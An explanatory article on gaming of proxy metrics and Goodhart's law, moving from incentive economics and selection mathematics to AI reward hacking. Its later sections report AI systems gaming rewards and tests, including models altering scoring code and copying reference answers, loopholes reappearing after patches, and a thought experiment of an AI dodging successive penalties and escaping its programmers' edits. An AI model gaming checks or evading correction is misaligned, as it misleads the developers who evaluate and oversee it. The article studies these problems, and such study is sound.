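# Gaming of imperfect proxy metrics, and whether exposing their errors stops it

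## What is a proxy metric, and what counts as gaming it?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure or reward directly. For example, a school system that wants children to learn may reward test scores, and a government that wants clean air may judge its cities by their air-monitor readings. People choose these metrics because they usually move together with the goal. Someone games a metric when they benefit from a better number and improve it in a way that does nothing for the goal, or damages it. Economists, education researchers and, more recently, AI researchers have studied what happens when somebody discovers the fault in a metric, publishes it or repairs it.

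*Loopholes* (Jehiel and Newman, 2009) opens with examples of gaming. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, fitted its typewriters with counters and paid its stenographers by the keystroke. One typist was soon earning far more than the others because she ate lunch at her desk with one hand and used the other to hit the easiest key to reach as fast as she could. When California passed a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, riders complied by strapping helmets to their arms.

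Lincoln Electric wanted useful typing. That is the *true objective*, what whoever sets the rewards wants but cannot reward directly. The keystroke count is the *proxy*, the quantity the firm pays for instead. The firm is the *designer* (economists say "principal") and the typist is the *agent*, a word that also covers organisations and AI systems. An *error* in the proxy is a set of actions or cases that it scores higher or lower than the true objective would. Idle keystrokes are one such set, because the counter includes them all but they are worth nothing to the firm. *Gaming* means raising the proxy by exploiting its errors instead of serving the true objective. An *exploit* is a particular way of doing this, such as punching one key through lunch.

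In the helmet law, the state is the designer and the riders are the agents. The true objective, according to the California Highway Patrol (2026), is fewer head injuries, and the reward is avoiding a fine. Jehiel and Newman call the gap between the two a *loophole*, where the agent keeps to the letter of the scheme in a way that harms the designer. The designer cannot punish this because nobody has broken a rule. But gaming can shade into fraud. In another of Jehiel and Newman's cases, managers at the food company H.J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year, shifted the timing of shipments and also falsified invoice dates.

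Both designers made a *correction*, a change to the proxy or its rules meant to remove an error. Lincoln Electric replaced the keystroke count with fixed wages and close supervision. California kept its proxy but narrowed it. *Vehicle Code section 27803* now defines wearing a helmet as having it "on the person's head", with the straps fastened and a secure fit.

The helmet story is a useful illustration of how a rule can miss its purpose, but it doesn't establish how common arm-strapping was. Jehiel and Newman support it with the present wording of the code, which can't show how many riders ever strapped a helmet to an arm. Police in Orange County reported nearly total compliance in January 1992, days after the law took effect, according to *Most Motorcyclists Abide by Helmet Law, Authorities Say*, in the Los Angeles Times.

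### Gaming, honest improvement and chance

An agent can also raise a proxy honestly. Most Californian motorcyclists apparently did so under the state's 1992 helmet law, and the goal, rider safety, improved too. *37.5% Decline in Deaths Credited to Helmet Law*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that UCLA researchers credited the law with a 37.5% drop in motorcycle deaths in its first year and as many as 122 lives saved. Their study, *The effect of the 1992 California motorcycle helmet use law* (1994), compared police reports and death certificates from 1991 and 1992, and used motorcycle registrations to measure how many people were at risk of a crash. Registrations do not show whether owners rode less, which could explain part of the drop. But nonfatal head injuries also fell significantly, as one would expect if the helmets were protecting riders.

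A typist who practises until she is faster and a typist who taps a key without producing anything useful both raise the keystroke count, so the firm cannot tell from the count alone which of them it is paying for. To find out, someone has to check whether the goal was met in another way, such as by reading the letters or checking the hospital records.

Even then, gaming can be hard to identify, because it depends on why the agent acted as well as on what the agent did. In *F.I.G.H.T. v. Hannigan*, Circuit Judge Wiggins (1996) described how the helmet law worked in practice. The federal safety standard calls for laboratory impact and penetration tests, which no rider or traffic officer can run at the roadside. Manufacturers therefore test their own helmets and attach a sticker marked "DOT", for Department of Transportation. A California appeals court had held in 1993 that riders need only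 wear a helmet with that certification. The state thus had a proxy for its proxy, which passed weak helmets with a sticker and failed strong ones without it. Two riders can buy the same weak helmet in purchases that look identical, but one who trusts the sticker in good faith benefits from the error without gaming, while one who picks the helmet because it is light and the sticker will satisfy the police is gaming.

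An agent can exploit a measurement error when it depends on something the agent can choose, which random error does not. Suppose the keystroke counter misses one stroke in a hundred at random. Its readings are wrong, but nothing the typist does will raise her average count for the same number of strokes.

### From monetary targets to a general law

The best-known name for the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relationship in Britain between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since interest rates alone seemed able to control the money supply. The relationship for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, broke down within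 a couple of years. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the policy change itself. Banks that were now free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. This raised broad money far above the level predicted from incomes. The relationship for narrow money held up.

Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. Goodhart was struck that similar relationships were breaking down in most developed countries, and that the measure the central bank had chosen almost always broke down worst. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly proposed "Goodhart's Law", that a regularity found in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His own later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a throwaway line based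 on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since 1969 and may deserve credit for making it first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law alongside Goodhart's. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to track. This is closer to gaming than Goodhart's own case, because Campbell was concerned with people who manipulate a figure because decisions depend on it. The British banks in Goodhart's case were chasing market share and had no stake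 in the money figures themselves.

The wording most people know today is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than Goodhart's, but it is also a stronger claim, because she stated as a rule without exceptions what he had described as a tendency. California's helmet law seems to be an exception, since the state made helmet-wearing a target, most riders met it, and deaths fell.

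### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that the slogan runs together.

*Regressional* failure comes from selecting on a noisy measure. If a score is true quality plus random noise, selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. Suppose a firm hires the top scorers on a single typing test, where skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of results and both follow a bell curve. Applicants who score 20 words a minute above the average will, on average, have a true speed only 10 above it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

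*Extremal* failure occurs when optimizing for a proxy pushes it outside the range in which anyone checked it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so a damage forecast based on its readings can work in ordinary weather but fail in the worst storms.

In *causal* failure, the designer's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a planner who uses wind-speed records to decide where to put windmills, and builds many in one place, changes the wind that the records described.

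*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty on dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the designer ignored or assumed was constant, and increases it. Lincoln Electric, for example, presumably assumed that people press keys only to type something.

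Gaming, as defined above, is adversarial failure. The categories overlap because an agent can cause any of the other effects on purpose, for instance by pushing a proxy into a range where it no longer works. Separating them is still useful because a remedy for one may not work against another. For example, averaging five typing tests instead of one would reduce the role of luck in hiring, but averaging five days of keystroke counts would not help against idle keystrokes, which the typist can produce every day. The economics of multi-task incentives studies why rewards draw effort toward whatever the metric counts.

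The same problem in AI systems is called *reward hacking*, which means that the system games the reward or test its developers use to train or score it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. The program learned to keep circling through three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. In an older case, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that would walk or crawl to a target, but got tall, rigid ones that reached it by falling over. He corrected this by making taller creatures start further away.

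The systems in these cases need not understand that they are cheating, because training or artificial evolution strengthens whatever scores well, including exploits. More recent language models can also reason about how a test works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some had altered the code that scored them or copied reference answers they came across.

### What it means to expose an error

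"Exposing an error" in a metric can mean that the designer learns of the error, that the agents learn of it, or that the designer changes the metric. The third is strictly a correction, but people often don't distinguish it from the other two, and talk as if a known error had already been fixed.

A designer's knowledge of gaming does not by itself change the reward for it. The typist at Lincoln Electric knew about her idle keystrokes before the firm did. The firm caught on when it noticed her pay, but each idle stroke earned her the same amount until the firm changed the scheme. Knowing about the idle strokes allowed the firm to rewrite the rule, watch more closely, or put less weight on the count. A designer may also choose to do nothing. Jehiel and Newman distinguish the cases in which a designer expects some cheating and tolerates it because stopping it would cost more. *Goodhart's law*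 adds that authorities with a target to meet may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

If the agents learn of the error, gaming could increase or decrease. The other typists could all have copied their colleague if they had found out how she earned so much. But knowledge can also remove an agent's protection, as with the helmet sticker. In 1994 a California court qualified the earlier ruling, so that the sticker no longer protects a rider once someone has shown that the helmet fails the federal standard and the rider has actual knowledge of this. Under that rule, as Wiggins recounts it, riding in the same helmet can become an offence when the rider learns that it failed, even though the statute hasn't changed, which gives riders a reason not to find out.

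For an AI system, "learning of the error" can mean two things. The system's instructions may describe the error, or the system may exploit it by chance during training and learn to repeat that behavior without being told about the error.

Changing the metric is the only one of the three events that directly alters what an action earns. A fixed wage pays nothing for idle keystrokes, but it also pays nothing extra for honest ones, so Lincoln Electric needed supervisors to replace the incentive it had removed. Requiring riders to wear the helmet on their heads stops them from wearing it on their arms but doesn't address the sticker. Whether an agent who loses one exploit returns to honest work or finds another exploit depends on what else the metric misses and how much effort honest work takes. In Jehiel and Newman's model of loopholes, a rule that deters all cheating also leaves later designers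 with no cheating to observe, so they have less reason to keep the rule.

The events can happen separately and in any order. An auditor can find an error in private, and the designer can repair it without an announcement. A newspaper story can inform the designer, the agents and the public at the same time. Publishing a repair reveals the old exploit to every agent, including those who had never thought of it. If gaming then appears to fall, the news or the new rule may have reduced it, or agents may be hiding it better. Only a measure of the true objective taken independently of the proxy could rule out better concealment.

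## Why does rewarding a proxy lead to its errors being exploited?

Rewarding a proxy leads to its errors being exploited in two ways. Selecting the highest-scoring options favours those whose errors happen to raise their scores, even when nobody knows the errors exist. Agents also shift their effort towards whatever the proxy measures, because that earns the reward.

### Selection on a noisy score

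Suppose a designer scores many options, such as job applicants, research proposals or versions of a computer program, and keeps the best. Each option's score is M = G + ξ, where G is its true value and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Suppose also that G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and the same variance. The expected true value is then half the score, as in the typing test described earlier, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

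More generally, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from G. If the errors had a third of the variance of the true values, an option scoring 4 would be worth 3 on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the rule to errors that are related to the true value. With variance a for the true values, b for the errors and covariance c between them, the multiplier for high scores is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a is 4 and b is 1, independent errors give a multiplier of 0.8. A covariance of 1, meaning that errors tend to raise the scores of good options, lowers it to 0.71. A covariance of −1 raises it to 1, because errors then tend to lower the scores of good options.

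Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless. As a designer becomes pickier, the chosen options keep getting better, but more slowly than their scores suggest. The correlation between score and true value among the chosen options falls towards zero, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that it falls extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign".

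### When the errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous, but other kinds sometimes are, and this difference matters a great deal to someone who looks only at the top scores. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. In a *power law*, for instance, the chance of exceeding x falls only as a fixed power of x.

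An option worth 1 is more likely than an option worth 0 to score above a given threshold, but how much more likely depends on how the errors are distributed. The table shows this for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors with a mean of 1, and power-law errors whose chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−2.5.

| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
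|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 times likelier | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 15,000 times likelier | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

With normal errors, raising the bar keeps reducing the share of worthless options among those that pass. With exponential errors, raising it eventually stops reducing that share. With power-law errors, raising it eventually increases the share again, because an error big enough to carry a worthless option past 100 is nearly as likely as one big enough to carry a good option past it.

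El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the corresponding results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under exponential errors, the average true value of the selected options rises with the threshold and then levels off. Under power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average for all options, which is what choosing at random would give.

On the way down, high scores are misleading. With the power law from the table and a threshold of 4, the options that pass score 6 on average if they are worth 1, and 6.67 if they are worth 0. A worthless option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. A designer who ranks the passing options by score will therefore tend to put the worse ones first.

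El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all options, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

That rule is too pessimistic as general advice, because the outcome depends on whether the true values or the errors have the heavier tail. The rule comes from cases in which the true value has an upper limit and the error doesn't. In one example where the true values also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the errors, harm began only when the designer kept about one option in four million. If the true values have the heavier tail, the highest scores are an excellent guide to true value, because an extreme score most likely reflects an extreme true value.

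In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar split for wider classes of distributions, then examine which side of it AI training is on. They tested reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers in imitation of human judgments. The scores that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found only modest gains. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the tail of the scores rather than the tail of the errors, which would have required knowing the true quality of each text. Their theorems on selection also assume that error and true value are independent, which they acknowledge is probably not the case in practice.

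When the errors are not independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy can have much worse results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Harsher selection then drives the expected true value down without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the options with the least true value have the largest errors, and selection pushes the true value towards its minimum. A lighter tail speeds up the decline in this example, so the outcome doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

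El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm that suggests content to a user, asks whether the user wants more or less of some quality, and adjusts. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm on estimated user satisfaction, using a measure that underestimated how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already been shown. Across all versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on it had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. This is a toy simulation with parameters chosen to make the point, but it shows that the option that scores highest on a measure can be very poor even when the measure correlates well with the true goal overall.

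### What a designer can do with a known error distribution

A designer who knows how the errors are distributed can discount the scores, which in the first example above means halving them. The designer will then no longer be disappointed on average, which matters for deciding how much to pay for the winning option or whether to take it at all.

Halving every score corrects the average, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the designer still picks the same option. It also doesn't show which options scored well by luck. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 2, about a third of the options whose score is halved from 4 to 2 are really worth less than 0.6 or more than 3.4.

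Adjusting scores for their expected error can change which option is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 4 on a noisy measure has an expected value of 2, but one that scores 3 on a measure with a third of the error variance has an expected value of 2.25, so it is the better choice. If errors follow a power law, the designer may even do best to pass over the very highest scores, because past a certain point a higher score is a sign of a larger error.

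All this requires knowing the distribution of the proxy's errors, including its tail. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this is impossible for general-purpose AI systems because the developer's real goal has no exact mathematical form, and so neither does the gap between the goal and the proxy. Nobody can therefore tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. The tail is hard to estimate even for simpler proxies. A firm can read a sample of its typists' letters and estimate the usual error in the keystroke count, but the sample will contain few of the extreme cases that determine the tail. Maier and colleagues also treat harmful over-optimization as the plausible default. That seems too strong to me, because not knowing the tail is no evidence that it's heavy.

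Discounting also treats the errors as fixed, but once agents are paid by the score, they can increase those errors. If a designer subtracts the usual amount of inflation from everyone's score, each agent still gains as much as before by inflating their own.

### Effort follows the measure

Economists worked out this second mechanism in the early 1990s. Until then, the standard theory was that firms hesitate to tie pay closely to results because results depend partly on luck and workers dislike risky wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. In such jobs, paying for results affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

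Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills the tests measured. Both can be right, and the model gives a way to weigh the two effects against each other.

Suppose an extra unit of teaching tested skills is worth B₁, an extra unit of teaching untested skills is worth B₂, and each extra unit of the first displaces d units of the second. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate per unit of tested skill is B₁ − d × B₂. If an hour of drill displaces half an hour of essay writing, and essay writing is worth twice as much per hour, the best bonus is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. If essay writing is worth three times as much, the best bonus is negative. The two kinds of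 teaching can also support each other, in which case d is negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive d from the teacher's costs of effort. If the teacher dislikes risk, they divide the whole expression by a number above 1, which grows with the noise in the test.

Their first proposition covers an extreme case, such as a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into these. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and on a fixed wage will work those hours and willingly divide them however the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The best contract is therefore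 a fixed wage, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk. Even a tiny bonus has this effect because hours are perfectly interchangeable between the tasks and the builder has no preference between them. A builder who took some pride in careful work would not abandon it for so little.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains such as McDonald's as evidence. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profits. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, but a manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down. This evidence fits the theory, but it shows only which contracts firms chose, because the studies did not observe managers neglecting a restaurant for a bonus.

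Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, concluded that basing pay on anything other than the designer's actual objective generally does not produce the best effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. In Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent knows more than the designer about the circumstances and spreads effort wrongly across them. For example, a salesperson may know which customers will cancel within a month. The firm wants effort spent on the others, but the commission is the same for both.

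*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later rated performance measures on risk, which is the noise that the agent can't control, and distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what serves the goal.

### Measuring more can make things worse

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this theory to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several tasks. Each task has a true weight w, its importance to the designer, and each measured task also has a reward weight r. The agent acts as if a measured task had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − λ)w. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, and 1 − λ is the extent to which training has instilled the designer's own priorities.

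We can check what follows from this in a small example with three tasks, whose true weights are 1, 1 and 3. Effort e on a task produces output 2√e, so each further unit of effort adds less than the last. The effort budget is 3, λ is 0.5, and every measured task has a reward weight of 1. The agent maximizes its own objective by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights it acts on. The last column repeats the calculation with equal true weights.

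| Tasks measured | Effort on tasks 1, 2, 3 (weights 1, 1, 3) | True value (weights 1, 1, 3) | True value (weights 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27, 0.27, 2.45 | 11.49 | 6.00 |
| Task 1 | 0.86, 0.21, 1.93 | 11.11 | 5.66 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 0.71, 0.71, 1.59 | 10.92 | 5.77 |
| All three | 0.50, 0.50, 2.00 | 11.31 | 6.00 |

When the proxy measures only task 1, the true value is 11.11. When it also measures task 2, the true value drops to 10.92, even though the proxy now covers two of the three tasks. The output of task 2 rises by 0.75, but part of the effort for this comes from the other two tasks, so the output of task 1 falls by 0.17 and that of task 3 by 0.26. Task 3 counts three times as much as each of the others, so its loss lowers the true value by 0.77, and the net change is a drop of 0.19. When the three tasks matter equally, the same change raises the true value from 5.66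 to 5.77.

Whether the change helps or hurts depends on whether it brings the ratios between the agent's weights closer to the true ratios. With only task 1 measured, the agent acts on weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so tasks 2 and 3 both get half the weight they should have relative to task 1. Rewarding task 2 corrects its weight relative to task 1 but distorts its weight relative to task 3. If task 3 carries most of the value, the net effect is harmful.

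The size of the reward matters too. In the unequal case, a reward on task 2 of less than about 0.37 would have raised the true value slightly, but the reward of 1 is too large to do so. The choice of which task to measure matters at least as much. Measuring task 3 alone gives 11.43, the best result in the table among the rows where something is measured.

The first row, where nothing is measured, has the best result because the agent's total effort is fixed, so rewards can only misdirect effort and never increase it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, total effort responds to pay, and increasing effort is usually the reason for offering a reward. The three-task example is therefore a fair test of how adding a metric redirects effort, but it can't show that people would be better off without metrics.

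Wang and Huang are wrong that distortion always grows as evaluators cover a smaller share of an AI system's work. They prove that this share falls towards zero as the system gets more tools, provided that the combinations of tools multiply faster than the budget for evaluating them. They then conclude that the system's distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with better coverage. But the proposition they cite, their first, doesn't establish that distortion always grows as coverage shrinks, and the move from one measured task to two is a counterexample. Their conclusion also fails in the long run. With equal weights and one measured task out of three, the agent loses 0.34 of a possible 6. With one measured task out of a hundred, and the same reward on it, the agent loses 0.17 of a possible 34.64, because a single reward distorts little among so many other tasks.

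Wang and Huang's "distortion index", the weight the agent acts on divided by the true weight, has a similar problem. They take a value below 1 to mean that a measured task gets too little effort. But if the reward on task 1 is lowered to 0.5 and nothing else is measured, task 1 has an index of 0.75 and still gets about twice its ideal share of effort, because the other tasks have an index of 0.5. Whether a task gets too much or too little effort depends only on how its index compares with those of the other tasks.

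### Is reward hacking "not a correctable bug"?

Wang and Huang present their first proposition as proof that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The proposition itself holds if the designer measures at least one task. An unmeasured task keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, while every measured task keeps more. Because the budget is fixed, total effort must shift from the unmeasured tasks to the measured ones, and the true value falls below its maximum.

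In the example with only task 1 measured, the size of the loss depends on λ. The loss is 0.38 when λ is 0.5, but less than 0.01, out of 11.49, when λ is 0.1. The proposition holds in both cases, but few designers would worry about the second loss.

The value of λ is also an assumption, and developers can change it. Wang and Huang define λ as a quantity to estimate by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation. They also describe developers who record an AI system's failures and feed the corrections back into training, which in their terms lowers λ for the tasks involved. The proposition allows for such corrections, since it requires only that λ never reaches zero.

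Wang and Huang's other main assumption, that measurement is always incomplete, is plausible for most work, but their argument doesn't establish it. They argue that a finite evaluation can't record every aspect of quality, and that a single overall score therefore covers only one dimension. But a single number can depend on any number of tasks. The true value in their own model is such a number, and an agent rewarded on it would have no reason to distort anything. Their argument needs some quality the designer cares about to have no effect on the score. Whether that is true depends on the particular evaluation, and they accept that it can be false in formal verification, where a proof covers every requirement. Even complete measurement isn't enough if the rewards are set wrongly. In the last row of the table, the designer measures all three tasks but gets only 11.31 out of 11.49 because the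 reward on task 3 is too low.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also hypothesize in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking is more than a simple bug. An evaluator compresses many qualities into a simple score, so it may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. A better evaluator could tell those two apart, so their case against relying on patches depends on two further claims about training, neither of which follows from compression alone. The first is that strong optimization pushes AI systems into whatever blind spots remain. The second is that systems and evaluators adapt to each other during training in ways that preserve those blind spots.

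The word "equilibrium" can also mislead, because here it means only the agent's best response to a fixed evaluation. The designer never revises the evaluation in this model, so the model can't show that corrections fail. Wang and Huang leave a version with repeated moves to future work.

Finally, every task in the model is worth something to the designer, so none is like the typist's idle keystrokes. Suppose the three-task agent, with task 1 measured, also has a worthless fourth action that the proxy rewards at 1. The agent spends 0.2 of its effort on that action, and the true value falls from 11.11 to 10.73. If the designer stops rewarding the action and changes nothing else, that effort returns to the three real tasks and the true value returns to 11.11. In this model, ending the reward for a worthless action always helps, though some of the freed effort would go to other worthless actions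 if the proxy rewarded them too.

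## When one error is corrected, does the agent move to the next?

The three-task agent in the last example spread its effort across everything that earned a reward, so when it stopped spending effort on a worthless action, it put that effort back into real work. But if an agent puts all its effort into the highest-scoring action and the designer bans that action, the agent switches to the next-highest-scoring one, which may be just as worthless.

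*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an agent barred from one action will often switch to a close variant of it. Similar actions usually score well for the same reason, so the agent can make the smallest change that avoids the penalty.

### An AI told to make people happy

In the article's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it works out that heroin would produce more happiness and plans to administer it. The programmers see the plan in time and subtract 100 units of utility from any outcome in which the AI gives humans heroin. The AI becomes slightly more capable and plans to use cocaine. The programmers then penalize every drug on the current list of prohibited drugs, and the AI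 plans to research a new drug that isn't on the list.

The programmers end that research by penalizing the AI for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. When the programmers penalize that too, it plans to pay humans to do it. The programmers extend the penalty to all involuntary drugging for happiness, whoever does it, with an exception so that the AI won't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. The AI turns to an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After the programmers penalize persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, which no penalty covers.

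Penalties don't fully solve the problem because each one misses close variants of the behavior it penalizes, and because the AI keeps discovering new options. Some penalties restore good behavior for a time, but only because the AI hasn't yet found anything worse that scores better. Anyone testing the corrected system at that point would find nothing wrong.

The argument applies only when an agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too complicated for the designer to list all the relevant alternatives, and the designer can't define the goal exactly. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who bans the center square can check that no other square works almost like it. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to keep correcting which final positions it counts as good.

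The happiness story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often real agents behave this way. The article adds that people often respond to a ban with something that barely complies if they expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law, but it gives no examples.

### How many corrections does it take?

Suppose a typist can earn 10 by typing letters the firm needs, 20 by hitting one key repeatedly, 19 by alternating between two keys, or 18 by retyping an old letter. The needed letters are worth 10 to the firm, and the three exploits are worth nothing.

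The firm stops paying for repeats of the same key, so the typist alternates between two. It then stops paying for nonsense, so she retypes an old letter. After two corrections her score has dropped from 20 to 18, and the firm still has no useful typing. She types real letters only when the firm stops paying for letters it didn't order.

The gaming stops when no remaining exploit leaves the agent better off than honest work, after allowing for the trouble and risk involved. The firm therefore doesn't need to close every exploit. Suppose trouble and the risk of dismissal reduce the typist's gains from the three exploits by 2, 7 and 12, to 18, 12 and 6. Two corrections are now enough, because the remaining exploit, retyping old letters, leaves her with less than honest work does, even though the firm still counts the keystrokes.

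Later exploits may also do less harm. If the typist has time for real work worth 4 when she alternates keys, and produces spare copies worth 7 to the firm when she retypes letters, then every correction leaves the firm better off.

| Exploits closed | Typist's score | True value | True value if later exploits cost more | True value if later exploits do less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
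| One key | 19 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One key, two keys | 18 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When each new way of gaming the metric is harder than the last, each correction is also worthwhile if the firm has many typists with different skills. Suppose all 100 typists can profit from hitting one key, 60 of them can get away with alternating keys, and 30 of those can get away with retyping old letters. The first correction moves 40 typists to honest work, the second moves another 30, and the third moves the remaining 30. The average true value per typist rises from 0 to 4, then 7, then 10.

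A correction can also do damage. Suppose a typist who can no longer profit from idle keystrokes starts padding real letters with nonsense. If each padded letter costs the firm 5 in lost business, the correction has lowered the true value from 0 to −5.

The firm can't easily tell how many exploits are left. It would see the same two failed corrections whether one remained or a hundred. The score doesn't help either, because it barely moves while corrections fail and then drops from 18 to 10 when one succeeds. A manager who watches only keystrokes would think the successful correction was the worst one, and mistakes like this are one reason designers drop safeguards.

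### Closing one exploit or closing its class

The firm could have avoided two rounds by paying only for letters it had ordered, because that rule blocks all three exploits. Lincoln Electric's fixed wages also blocked a whole class of exploits, while California's "on the person's head" rule blocked only one.

The programmers in the happiness example did try to ban whole classes of actions. Their ban on forcible drugging covered drugs that didn't exist yet, and it ended the AI's search for new ones. But it banned only one method, and the AI had others. The programmers objected to the result, roughly people whose happiness leaves them with nothing else they value, and nobody knows how to write that down as a rule. Arbital compares this to the word "poisonous", which is simple for people to use although the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated.

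Wide bans can also block things the designer wants, which is why the programmers needed an exception for hospitals. The AI could then exploit any such exception. The article therefore recommends allowing only approved kinds of strategy, rather than everything that isn't banned. Designers then don't have to keep banning new variants, but the AI can't use any good strategy that nobody has thought to approve.

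AI systems do get around narrow corrections. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated regulatory settings and patched each loophole they found. New loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds because many patches addressed an exploit's wording but left its mechanism intact.

In the comments on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with the basic argument but doubts its importance. He expects nobody to seriously try to build an advanced AI that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, because that approach looks hopeless for many reasons. Yudkowsky replies that the problem arises whenever an AI searches a rich set of options for the one that scores highest on any measure, and he expects other designs to end up doing this too. Developers have, however, relied on piecemeal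 corrections in training, since Wang and colleagues urge them to move beyond "ad-hoc behavioral patches".

### Reading a correction as evidence

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Stuart Armstrong proposes a way to stop an AI from moving to the next error when one is corrected. An AI that treats "avoid X" as a rule will avoid only X. If it interprets the instruction as "the designer is telling me to avoid X", it can infer what kind of thing the designer is worried about, much as image classifiers learn a general idea of a dog from particular photographs.

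In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. After it runs over a baby, its designers add a penalty of 100 for babies, and it runs over vases instead. Suppose the robot generalizes from a few labelled examples and estimates that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. Each unknown object in its path carries an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.7. The robot's best route takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −12.3.

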